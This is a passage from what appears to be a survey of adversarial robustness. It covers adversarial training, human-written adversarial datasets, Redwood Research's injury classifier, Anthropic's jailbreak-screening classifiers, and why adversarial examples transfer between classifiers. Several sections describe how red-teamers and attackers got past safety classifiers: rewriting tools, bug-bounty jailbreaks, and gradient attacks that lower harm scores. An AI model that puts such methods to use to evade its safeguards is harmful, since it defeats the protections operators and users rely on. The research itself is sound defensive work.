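These scores partly reflect the strength of the attacks. The ℓ∞ budgets go up to 0.1, about three times the usual size, and the ℓ2 budgets go up to 2.5, about five times the usual size. But the ℓ∞-trained network still scored only 1.3% in the twelve-attack test described earlier, which used more ordinary strengths.

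Spatial distortions were the hardest to resist. Improvements that help against attacks limited by a single norm did not reliably help in the worst case. When Dai and colleagues trained on perceptually limited changes, using a million generated images raised the average score but left the worst-case score about the same. Longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score. The two smaller networks generally scored higher than the two larger ones.

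### Updating a defence as new attacks appear

A developer who cannot anticipate every attack could instead update the classifier when a new one appears. *Position* (2024) argues for this goal and criticises earlier work for treating a classifier as fixed once it is in use. Dai and colleagues (2025) test a method called continual robust training, in which the developer first trains a network on the known attacks for 100 epochs, then fine-tunes it for ten more whenever a new attack appears.

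Fine-tuning on the new attack alone makes the network forget earlier ones. A network trained on ℓ2 changes had 69.7% accuracy against them, which dropped to 45.5% after fine-tuning on StAdv. To reduce this loss, Dai and colleagues add a penalty to both stages of training:

λ · max ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂,

where h(x) is the network's list of scores for the clean image, x′ ranges over the changes the current attack may make, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. They proved that the gap between the network's losses under two attacks is limited by how far each attack can move these scores, plus a term for sampling error. With the penalty, accuracy against ℓ2 changes fell only from 69.8% to 62.2%.

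The penalty also helped before the new attack was known. In the same experiment, it raised the first network's accuracy under StAdv from 2.1% to 48.2% and lowered clean accuracy by less than two percentage points.

The full test introduced four attacks in turn: ℓ2 changes, StAdv, ℓ∞ changes and colour shifts. The table compares ways of adding colour shifts, the last attack. "Sampled" methods use one attack per batch, and the fine-tuning version more often chooses attacks with higher recent losses.

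| Method | Average accuracy | Union accuracy | Time for the last update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch, worst-case strategy | 54.2% | 37.4% | 61.1 hours |
| Retraining from scratch, sampled | 54.3% | 30.8% | 13.2 hours |
| Fine-tuning, worst-case strategy | 57.7% | 36.0% | 8.5 hours |
| Fine-tuning, sampled | 54.4% | 29.4% | 2.3 hours |
| Fine-tuning, sampled, with penalty | 58.9% | 34.9% | 3.4 hours |

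The penalty raised the sampled method's union accuracy by 5.5 points. Worst-case fine-tuning without the penalty did slightly better and took about the same total time over all four stages, nearly 27 hours, because the penalty doubles the initial training time. The penalty's main advantage is therefore quicker updates, which give attackers less time to exploit a new attack. On CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, retraining from scratch beat fine-tuning.

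### New shapes and new colours

An update is more useful if training on one version of an attack also protects against its variants. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested this with visible overlays of coloured polygons in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They fine-tuned three copies of ResNet50, a standard ImageNet network, for three epochs with overlays on half the training images. One copy was trained on a single pattern of triangles in one colour scheme, another on that pattern in two colour schemes, and the third on random patterns in both schemes.

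All three fine-tuned copies resisted new structures well. Overlays of five-sided and 20-sided polygons made the original network misclassify 38.7% and 46.8% of the images it had classified correctly without them, while every copy misclassified less than 16%. Changing the number of polygons, rotating the pattern or making it more opaque also had little effect on the copies, although the rotated pattern was a weak attack even on the original network. The copies scored 75% to 77% on clean images, compared with 80% for the original.

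Protection did not carry over well to new colours. The copy trained on one colour scheme did worse on the other two, and all three copies did worse on a scheme none had seen. The copy trained on random patterns in two schemes did best when both the shapes and the colours were new, which suggests that more varied training helps.

Zimmerli and colleagues also compared the network fine-tuned on triangles with six people, on pictures from ten easy classes overlaid with dense, half-opaque hexagons. The original network labelled 26.2% of the pictures correctly, the fine-tuned network 87.2%, and the people 93.3% on average.

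The same study compared 36 image models, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, to see whether more ordinary training data would protect against such changes. Attack success rates were on average 3.2 percentage points lower with ten times more data, but the models trained on more data also tended to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues separated the two factors, a tenfold increase in data accounted for a drop of only 0.5 points, and a tenfold increase in model size accounted for a drop of 12.5. The models also differed in design and data quality, so these figures do not isolate the effect of size.

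None of the attacks in the study used gradients or searched for the overlay that would most reduce a particular network's accuracy. The results therefore measure how well a network classifies images with unfamiliar distortions. An attacker who optimised the colours and shapes against that network would probably reduce its accuracy further.

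## Does a fixed or hand-written set of adversarial examples help?

The polygon overlays came from a fixed recipe that did not depend on the network's current weights. Many developers similarly collect difficult examples once, store them with their correct labels, and use them for training or testing. Training on such a set usually helps a classifier with similar examples and can make new failures slower to find, but attackers have still found such failures.

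### Why a stored set leaves a classifier open to attack

As the linear example showed, a classifier can learn to recognise stored changes and stay vulnerable to new ones. Even when this doesn't happen, a low loss on a stored set guarantees good behaviour at only one altered point in the region around each image. An attacker can run PGD on the finished network to search the rest of the region.

Stored sets remain common for text because new examples are hard to label automatically. A small limit on how much a photograph can be altered is supposed to guarantee that it keeps its label, but inserting the word "not" into a sentence can reverse the meaning, so a person usually has to read each new text example. Nobody can do that thousands of times per training run, so developers collect the examples in batches.

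### Photographs that are hard without any alteration

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), the dataset's developers gathered pictures that users had uploaded and tagged, ran a ResNet-50 on them, and discarded every picture that the network labelled correctly or got wrong with low confidence. They also removed pictures that showed several objects by hand. This left 7,500 images from 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

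These pictures differ from the adversarial examples discussed so far because they have no original version, no perturbation budget and no attacker. The ResNet-50 used as the filter fails on them by design, so only other networks' scores are informative. Those networks often fail too, which suggests that they share weaknesses. The set is for testing only. A high score on it shows that a classifier handles unusual photographs well, but an attacker with access to the gradients could still alter any of them to fool it.

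### Sentences that people write to fool a model

Several text data sets come from people who try to fool a working model. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) applies this method to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a sentence follows from a given passage. Its developers collected examples in three rounds and set aside a test set from each. They trained a new model after each round, so later writers had to fool a stronger one. A score on these tests mostly measures whether a model has overcome the weaknesses of the particular models the writers tried to fool. Training on the data gave the best results at the time on several ordinary benchmarks.

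Dynabench is an online platform for the same kind of work. A writer enters an example, sees the model's answer immediately, and can use it to plan the next attempt. Other people then check the label. The platform produces a data set and a fooling rate, which is the share of examples that people answer correctly but the model does not. If developers keep replacing the model, the fooling rate measures how well it resists new human attacks, which a stored test set cannot measure.

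### A randomised test on question answering

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested whether such examples make better training data than ordinary ones. They ran the experiment on Dynabench's interface, randomly assigning 741 people to three groups. Everyone read short Wikipedia passages and wrote five questions about each, marking the answers in the text. One group tried to fool the language model BERT, another tried to fool the model ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without a model. The first two groups earned 75 cents per passage plus 15 cents for every question that fooled the model, so fooling it with all five questions doubled their pay.

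The researchers then gave each training set the same number of questions per passage. For example, if three of the five questions on a passage had fooled BERT, the first set included those three, the second included three drawn at random from the same group's attempts, and the third included three from the group without a model. Each set contained about 11,300 questions.

The table shows the percentage of RoBERTa's answers that exactly matched the correct text. RoBERTa is a third model that none of the writers had faced.

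| Test set | Trained on successful attempts | Trained on random attempts | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial questions against RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| Adversarial questions against BERT | 30.2 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
| DROP | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| NewsQA | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| TriviaQA | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |
| SearchQA | 15.3 | 17.0 | 24.9 |

Training on adversarial data improved results on the first three tests, which people had also written to fool models, and worsened them on the other three. When the researchers trained BERT itself, ordinary questions gave significantly better results than adversarial ones on nine of twelve outside data sets, and the difference was more than ten points on six of those nine.

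Mixing in BERT's original 23,100 training questions reduced the losses but did not always remove them. On SearchQA, BERT scored 11.3 after training on the original questions alone. Adding ordinary questions raised the score to 13.6, while adding successful adversarial questions instead lowered it to 8.7.

The writers' choice of questions probably explains much of this. BERT seems to have been good at finding dates and names, so writers who wanted the bonus avoided asking for them. Among 1,130 questions that fooled BERT, only 50 began with "when", compared with 148 in an ordinary set of the same size. The adversarial writers also asked more questions that required working with numbers. A model trained on their questions gets less practice at common tasks and more at rare ones.

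This may also be why random attempts were generally better training data than successful ones. Random attempts include questions the model could already answer, which keeps the mixture closer to normal.

### Twenty rounds of collection

Kaushik and colleagues collected their questions against models that never changed. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested whether retraining the model between rounds would do better. They used natural language inference and limited the task to ten paragraphs so that a model could improve quickly. One group of writers faced a model that the researchers retrained after every round, a second faced a model that never changed, and a third had no model. Each group wrote 550 sentences per round for 20 rounds.

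The final test consisted of about 980 sentences that researchers had written about the same ten paragraphs without trying to fool any particular model. For the first four rounds, training on ordinary sentences gave the highest accuracy. Their benefit then levelled off, while the adversarial data kept helping. After 20 rounds, the model trained on sentences from the first group reached 84.4% and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data. People averaged 93.2%.

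The fooling rate stayed roughly constant for the unchanging model but fell for the retrained one. People also wrote longer and more varied sentences for the retrained model, and these contained fewer accidental clues to the label. A classifier that saw only the sentence, without the paragraph, guessed 69.7% of the labels correctly, compared with 75.4% for the ordinary data.

The data also helped ALBERT, a model that had played no part in the collection. It reached 85.8% with the data from the retrained model and 83.1% with ordinary data. Adversarial examples cost about twice as much to collect as ordinary ones, but Wallace and colleagues still found a small adversarial set more cost-effective than a large ordinary set.

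Twenty rounds taught the model to handle new sentences about ten familiar paragraphs, but the improvement did not extend to other material. On two outside test sets, all three final models scored about the same as the starting model. The experiment avoided the losses that Kaushik and colleagues saw, but it does not show that the method produces a generally robust model.

### A classifier trained to recognise injuries

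Average accuracy matters less if a single failure could be disastrous. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) wanted a classifier that would almost never miss a dangerous case, and practised on a harmless task. A language model continued short story excerpts by one sentence, and the classifier had to block any continuation in which a character was injured.

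They started with 166,210 labelled excerpts and collected adversarial examples in three stages:

1. Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand, most of them aimed at injuries that the classifier would miss.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased earlier examples. The researchers kept 12,514 paraphrases that the classifier had accepted as safe, and people labelled them.
3. Contractors wrote 4,904 more with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's injury score.

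After each stage, the researchers trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. They removed an equal number of ordinary excerpts each time, so that no improvement could come from a larger training set.

The contractors then attacked the classifiers again. Training on the stored examples had roughly doubled the average time they needed to find a failure. With the tool, it rose from 13 minutes for the original classifier to 26 minutes for the final one. Without the tool, it rose from 20 minutes to 44. The final classifier also caught many of the examples written against its predecessors.

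But the new examples written against the final classifier fooled the earlier classifiers almost as often, so the training had missed most of the final classifier's remaining weaknesses rather than created them.

Performance on ordinary text did not change. In a test of 100,033 excerpts, 2,447 of which contained injuries, the original and final classifiers each missed two of the injuries. With so few misses, the test was unlikely to detect an improvement. The miss rate was low mainly because the threshold was very strict. The final classifier blocked any excerpt it gave more than a 0.18% chance of containing an injury, and it also blocked about a quarter of the harmless excerpts. This was acceptable for a story generator, which can try another sentence, and readers rated the filtered stories about as highly as unfiltered ones, but a chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless questions would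 be of little use.

Four months later, the team's organisation, Redwood Research, concluded in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) that the classifier was not robust and that the original announcement had been too positive. One researcher had taken about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool to produce a continuation in which a character dies violently and explicitly, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury.

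Redwood Research suggested several reasons. The contractors had tried to push the classifier's score as low as possible, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, and the training set contained few blatant ones. Many contractors also reused simple tricks. The researchers had updated the model only once during the last stage, so it had little chance to learn those tricks, which would have forced the contractors to find others.

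The organisation also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising telltale signs of the contractors' examples, the text equivalent of memorising stored pixel changes. It recommended many small rounds of collection with retraining after each, which would bring the procedure closer to adversarial training on images. The classifier's small size may have been another obstacle. With an ordinary threshold of 50%, it still let through more than 99% of the held-out examples written with the tool, although most of them contained injuries.

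### Classifiers that screen chatbot traffic

Companies now use similar classifiers to screen conversations with chatbots. The main threat is a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards. An attacker can write any text, so no perturbation budget applies. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, which works on most questions in a dangerous field.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, trains its screening classifiers on synthetic examples instead of relying on human writers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The method then has four steps:

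1. A language model without refusal training writes questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Automated tools translate and paraphrase these examples or add known jailbreak techniques.
3. A language model writes further attacks from descriptions of known techniques.
4. The developers add a large pool of ordinary harmless conversations and train one classifier for questions and another for answers.

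The answer classifier updates its prediction with every new word or word fragment, so it can stop a reply partway through. If a new threat appears, the developers can change the constitution and generate new data, which is much faster than hiring people to write it.

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions in different ways. For one, a prototype, they offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and about 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to find one. Nobody obtained answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical.

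A later version was cheap enough to use. It reduced the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%, including on techniques that the developers had left out of the training data. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The paper does not report a comparable human attack on this version, so it does not show that one system has both the low refusal rate and the prototype's resistance to human attackers. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a bug bounty programme on the first generation eventually produced one universal jailbreak.

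The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), uses the same kind of synthetic data but changes how the classifiers work. An "exchange" classifier reads each answer together with the question. To save computation, a lightweight classifier screens all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a stronger one. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum computed from the chatbot's internal activity. The second stage combines the probe's score with that of a separate language model.

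The table compares the four systems the researchers tested. A jailbreak is high-risk if it gets a system to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Computation is relative to the first-generation design, which the researchers rebuilt for the comparison.

| System | Computation | High-risk jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
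|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two language-model stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then combined classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is the clearest result. Anthropic says the final system uses about 1% of the computation needed to run the chatbot. In a like-for-like comparison, false refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% in the rebuilt first-generation system to 0.05%. Anthropic describes the reduction as 87%, measured from a rate of 0.38%.

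The gain in robustness is also uncertain because jailbreaks were rare and the systems guarded different Claude models. At the first-generation rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none would occur by chance about 12% of the time. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in roughly 1,700 hours. That is encouraging, but the two-stage system had also withstood universal jailbreaks in its bounty programme before outside experts found some with considerable effort and automated tools.

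An average refusal rate can hide higher rates for particular users. Sharma and colleagues found that false refusals rose more for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic. In August 2026, Anthropic adjusted the biology classifiers on Claude Fable 5 after they blocked too many harmless questions. Afterwards, 85% fewer biology questions triggered a downgraded service, according to a company figure reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026). The model still restricts requests about professional biology research and drug development.

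Developers try to prevent such mistakes by training on harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a screening classifier with publicly available weights, uses a synthetic data set of about 1.26 million prompts, of which 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a forbidden category, and 17% are ordinary requests. The harmful prompts and the similar harmless ones come in matched groups, so the classifier cannot succeed just by reacting to a sensitive subject.

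Synthetic data still covers only the attacks that its developers and their models come up with, but real traffic can supply others. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that Anthropic has added, in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation after responding. On Claude Fable 5, this check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Those figures measure agreement with another classifier, which can be wrong. However, since June 2026 the check has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, and Anthropic has used its findings to improve its other classifiers.

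## Why do different classifiers make the same mistakes?

An adversarial example made for one classifier often fools others, even those with a different design. This transfer limits how much a second classifier can help.

### Transfer between two linear classifiers

Suppose two linear classifiers with weights w₁ and w₂ both give an image a positive score, which is correct. An attacker who knows only the first one changes the image by −ε·sign(w₁). The first score falls by ε‖w₁‖₁, and the second falls by

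ε · w₂·sign(w₁).

The change to each input lowers the second classifier's score if the two classifiers' weights for that input have the same sign, and raises it if the signs differ. In the earlier example, each classifier has 3,072 weights of size 0.01, and ε is 8/255. If p is the share of inputs where the signs match, the second classifier's score falls by 0.96 × (2p − 1).

| Matching signs | Fall in the second score |
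|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 0.48 |
| 90% | 0.77 |
| 100% | 0.96 |

An image with a second score of 0.5 changes its label once about 76% of the two classifiers' weights match in sign. Two classifiers trained for the same task can easily agree that much, because the sign of a weight mostly reflects whether brightness at that point goes with one label or the other, which both classifiers learn from the data.

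### How often adversarial examples transfer

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, measured transfer on MNIST digits between five kinds of classifier. Besides neural networks, they used:

- logistic regression, a linear method;
- a support vector machine, which places the boundary between classes as far as possible from the training examples;
- a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about pixel values;
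- a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training images.

They first split the training images into five separate sets of 10,000 and trained one classifier of each kind on each set. Although no two classifiers of the same kind shared training images, at least 49% of the adversarial examples transferred between neural networks, and over 94% between logistic regression models. Rates were lower for the other three kinds.

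They then trained one classifier of each kind on all 50,000 images and attacked each one, in most cases changing each pixel by up to 0.25. The support vector machine misclassified 91% of the examples made for logistic regression. The decision tree was the most vulnerable overall, misclassifying 47% to 89% of the examples, depending on which classifier they were made for. The neural network was the least vulnerable, misclassifying 1% to 38%. The changes made for the decision tree were only about a tenth as large as the others, so results for its examples can't be compared fairly with the rest.

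A majority vote of all five classifiers failed on up to 44% of the examples, even though the attacker had targeted only one classifier. This is early evidence that using different kinds of classifier does not by itself make an ensemble safe.

Adversarial examples also transferred to classifiers hosted by commercial services. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier on Amazon's machine-learning service, queried the classifier 800 times, and trained their own logistic regression model on the labels it returned. Examples made for this substitute, with a perturbation limit of 0.3, fooled the Amazon classifier 96% of the time. The same approach fooled a classifier hosted by Google 89% of the time.

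An adversarial example can fool two classifiers without making them choose the same wrong label. According to the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a large 2017 study found that untargeted examples transfer easily, but that targeted ones rarely keep their target label. When there are only two labels, as in most malware detectors, classifiers that are wrong about the same example always choose the same wrong label.

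### What determines the rate

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, extended the linear calculation to other classifiers. For a small ℓ2 change of size ε, made with a substitute model, the target's loss rises by about

ε · ‖∇ₓL‖₂ · cos θ,

where ∇ₓL is the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the gradients of the two models. The first factor, the size of the target's gradient, measures how vulnerable the target is to any attack. The cosine is the share of a white-box attack's effect that survives the transfer. In the linear example it equals 2p − 1, so with 75% matching signs the attacker keeps half the effect.

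A third factor is how much the substitute's loss depends on the particular images it was trained on. If the loss would change a lot with different training images, the attack may exploit a weakness that no other model shares.

Demontis and colleagues tested this on a task of telling 8s from 9s, using 5,900 images to train the target and another 5,900 for the substitute. They trained each kind of classifier with strong and weak regularisation, a penalty that keeps the model simple. Simpler targets were harder to fool than complex ones of the same kind, but simpler substitutes produced examples that transferred better. Substitutes trained on a fifth of the data worked almost as well. The cosine between the substitute's and target's gradients predicted how close a transferred attack came to being as effective as a white-box one.

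Their tests included random forests, which are ensembles of many decision trees that vote. On digits, small changes designed to fool other models also fooled the forests. One tree chose between 8 and 9 by checking whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Forests resisted much better in a test on Android malware, where the attacker could add at most 30 features to a program, too few to be likely to affect every tree.

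### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

Many directions of attack work besides the gradient. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted how many mutually perpendicular changes could fool a classifier on the same image. If a full step along the gradient raises the loss five times as much as necessary, a step of the same length with a fifth of that effect is enough. Up to 25 such steps can be mutually perpendicular, because the squares of their cosines with the gradient cannot add up to more than 1, and each square is 1/25.

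On MNIST, they used a large ℓ2 budget of 5, equivalent to changing every pixel by 18% of its range. They found an average of 44 such directions for a simple neural network, and 25 of them also fooled a second, deeper network. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. Convolutional networks, the usual design for images, shared far fewer directions, with an average of 15 on the first network and about two that transferred to the second. Random mixtures still fooled the second network 63% of the time.

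Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far an image must move to reach each classifier's decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes. For most pairs of classifiers, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the image. In one comparison of two neural networks, the first network's boundary was 1.64 from the image in the adversarial direction, and the second network's boundary was on average 0.32 from the first. An attacker who moves an image slightly further than needed to fool one classifier will therefore usually fool both. When the second network had undergone adversarial training, the gap grew to 0.63, still too small to stop an attack of size 5.

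Adversarial examples do not always transfer, however. The same study trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and over 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. The researchers then added a signal to two central pixels, giving them opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A linear classifier cannot use this signal, because neither pixel is informative alone. The quadratic classifier can multiply the two values, and it learned to rely on their product. Both classifiers were still easy to fool, but the changes that fooled one no longer fooled the other. An attacker could still fool both by combining the two changes.

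### Real but fragile patterns

This artificial example suggests that classifiers share mistakes when they rely on the same patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of these patterns are real regularities in the data that people cannot see. They define a feature f as any number computed from the input, scaled to average zero. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

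E[y · f(x)] > 0.

It is robust if it still does so after the worst change δ within the budget:

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. The 10,000 weak features in the example by Tsipras and colleagues are non-robust because their average predicts the label almost perfectly, but an attacker can reverse that average. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

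Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea with two experiments. The first tried to remove the non-robust features from the CIFAR-10 training images:

1. Train a network adversarially, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
2. For each training image, pick another training image at random as a starting point.
3. Alter the starting image until the robust network's last internal layer responds to it almost as it does to the original image.
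4. Give the result the original image's label.
5. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way, and test it on normal CIFAR-10 images.

The starting image is random, so any of its features that the robust network ignores are unrelated to the new label. For comparison, Ilyas and colleagues built a second set the same way using an ordinary network.

| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 budget 0.25 | ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
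|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Built from the robust network | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Built from the ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the images gave an ordinarily trained network some robustness, though far less than adversarial training did.

The second experiment kept only the non-robust features:

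1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, choose a target class, either at random or by always taking the next class in the list.
3. Alter the image with 100 steps of PGD, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so that the network assigns it to the target class.
4. Store the altered image with the target class as its label. To a person, the set now looks mislabelled, with frogs called ships.
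5. Train a new network on this set alone, and test it on normal images with correct labels.

With random targets, the new network classified 63.3% of normal test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, even though its training labels were unrelated to what the pictures visibly showed. The altered images may still have contained faint traces of robust features, and a follow-up by Gabriel Goh found that these could account for a small part of the accuracy.

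The version with fixed targets avoids this doubt. It labels every picture of one class as the next class, so a network that learned from the visible content would get almost every normal image wrong. The new network still classified 43.7% of them correctly. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the two scores were 87.9% and 64.4%. The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that help identify the target class in normal images.

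This would explain transfer, because separately trained classifiers would find the same fragile patterns in the data. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target set, which they had made with a ResNet-50. As the theory predicts, the designs that learned most from the set were also the ones that ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often, though five designs is a small sample.

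More recent evidence comes from research on privacy. *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) made face-recognition networks rely more on non-robust features by adding training steps that reverse adversarial training. The networks remained accurate but became easier to attack.

The theory does not cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer and were useless for training a new network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and distinguishes them from examples that exploit non-robust features.

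### Are the patterns useful for anything else?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that a pattern can help with labelling without containing much information about the image. They rebuilt the robust and non-robust image sets and trained networks on them in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels, and the other three used no labels and had the network match two altered copies of the same picture, fill in hidden patches, or remove noise. They then trained a linear classifier on the features each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with normal images.

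On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for the robust set and 0.307 for the non-robust set. The non-robust images worked well for training on labels but poorly for the other three methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. They found the same problem with non-robust features taken from networks trained without labels.

They also questioned the first experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. A network trained on their robust set kept 18.9% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the least robust of the four training methods gave 0.23% accuracy.

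Ilyas and colleagues do not appear to have replied directly, but their definitions suggest an answer. They call a feature useful if it predicts the label, and a feature can do that without helping a network fill in missing patches. The objection therefore narrows the meaning of "real", but the result with mislabelled images still stands. The titles of two other papers suggest that the usefulness of fragile patterns depends on the task: *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) and *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (2024).

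Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred well between three different network designs trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when the design was the same. The training method mattered much more than the architecture, which is their most practical finding for anyone choosing members of an ensemble.

### Four text classifiers

A test on text also failed to show that classifiers disagree because their architectures differ. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) studied four classifiers that screen prompts for harmful content. Leong attacked one, DeBERTa, using gradients to choose text that would lower its harm score. After the attack, 49 of 100 prompts scored below DeBERTa's threshold for blocking. Leong then compared DeBERTa's scores on these prompts with the other three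 classifiers' scores, and raised an alarm when the gap was larger than on 95% of clean inputs.

Disagreement with Llama Guard, a language model adapted for screening, exposed 37 of the 49 prompts. Disagreement with Text-Moderation exposed 46, although Text-Moderation is an encoder like DeBERTa. Across the comparison, architecture explained only 1.1% of the variance in disagreement, and if architecture had no effect, a result at least that large would still arise by chance about 7% of the time (p = 0.070).

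Leong cautions that a design with four models "cannot rule out an effect". Besides architecture, the classifiers differ in things such as training data, and four models are too few to separate these influences. The attacker in this test ignored the second classifier. Another test used versions of DeBERTa saved at different points in training. There, an attacker with full access to both classifiers got both harm scores below the threshold on 11 of 20 prompts.

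## Can several different classifiers protect one another?

Ensemble defences combine several classifiers in the hope that their mistakes are independent, so that a majority vote is wrong less often than a single classifier. Suppose three classifiers each mislabel 30% of a batch of adversarial examples, independently of one another. The majority is wrong only when at least two of them are, which happens 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6% of the time. With eleven such classifiers, the figure drops to about 8%.

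The classifiers' mistakes are not independent, though, because adversarial examples transfer between them. The calculation also assumes that the attacker ignores the ensemble. An attacker who knows all three classifiers can look for one change that fools at least two of them, and an undefended network fails on nearly every image when attacked directly. How much an ensemble helps therefore depends on how much harder it is to fool two classifiers with the same change than to fool one.

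### Two linear classifiers under a joint attack

Two classifiers could split the 3,072 input values from the earlier linear example, each using 1,536 that the other ignores. If their weights have size 0.02, ‖w‖₁ is 30.72 for both. If both classify an image correctly with a score of 0.5, an ℓ∞ attacker can flip either classifier's label with a budget of 0.5/30.72, which is about 0.016, or 4/255.

The average of the two scores is still 0.5, and its weights have size 0.01 on all 3,072 values. Their absolute sum is again 30.72, so a budget of 0.016 is still enough to fool the ensemble, which is no more robust than either classifier alone. An ℓ∞ budget limits each value separately, so changing the first classifier's pixels doesn't reduce how much an attacker can change the second's.

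An ℓ2 limit applies to the combined change across all features. The smallest ℓ2 change that flips a linear classifier's label is the score divided by ‖w‖₂. This is 0.5/0.784 = 0.64 for either classifier alone and 0.5/0.554 = 0.90 for the average, an improvement by a factor of √2. With K such classifiers the factor is √K, so a tenfold improvement would take 100 classifiers.

These two classifiers share no pixels, so their gradients are perpendicular, but this does not protect them against an ℓ∞ attacker. To protect each other, they would need opposite signs on the same pixels, so that a change that lowers one score raises the other. If both classifiers used every pixel with unrelated signs, as in the earlier example, the attacker would need about twice the budget. But classifiers that learn from the same images tend to agree on the signs.

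### Do weak defences add up to a strong one?

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked three combinations of weak defences with full knowledge of each.

Feature squeezing classifies an image three times: unchanged, with fewer brightness levels, and after a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. It flags the image if the three outputs differ too much. Its designers expected the two operations to complement each other, because reducing the brightness levels erases small changes to many pixels and the filter erases large changes to a few.

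The second combination pairs a generalist classifier with a set of specialists. Each digit in MNIST has one specialist for the digits that attacks most often turn it into, and another for the remaining digits. An image gets full confidence only if the generalist and every specialist that covers the chosen label agree on it. The third combination has three unrelated detectors of adversarial examples and flags an image if any one of them does.

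He and colleagues needed few new ideas for their attacks. They minimised a single loss that covered the relevant parts of each defence, together with the size of the change to the image. They started from 100 random test images and dropped any that the classifier already got wrong. The attacks on the first two combinations succeeded on every remaining image. The table gives the average ℓ2 size of the changes.

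| Combination | Data set | No defence | Strongest part alone | Whole combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
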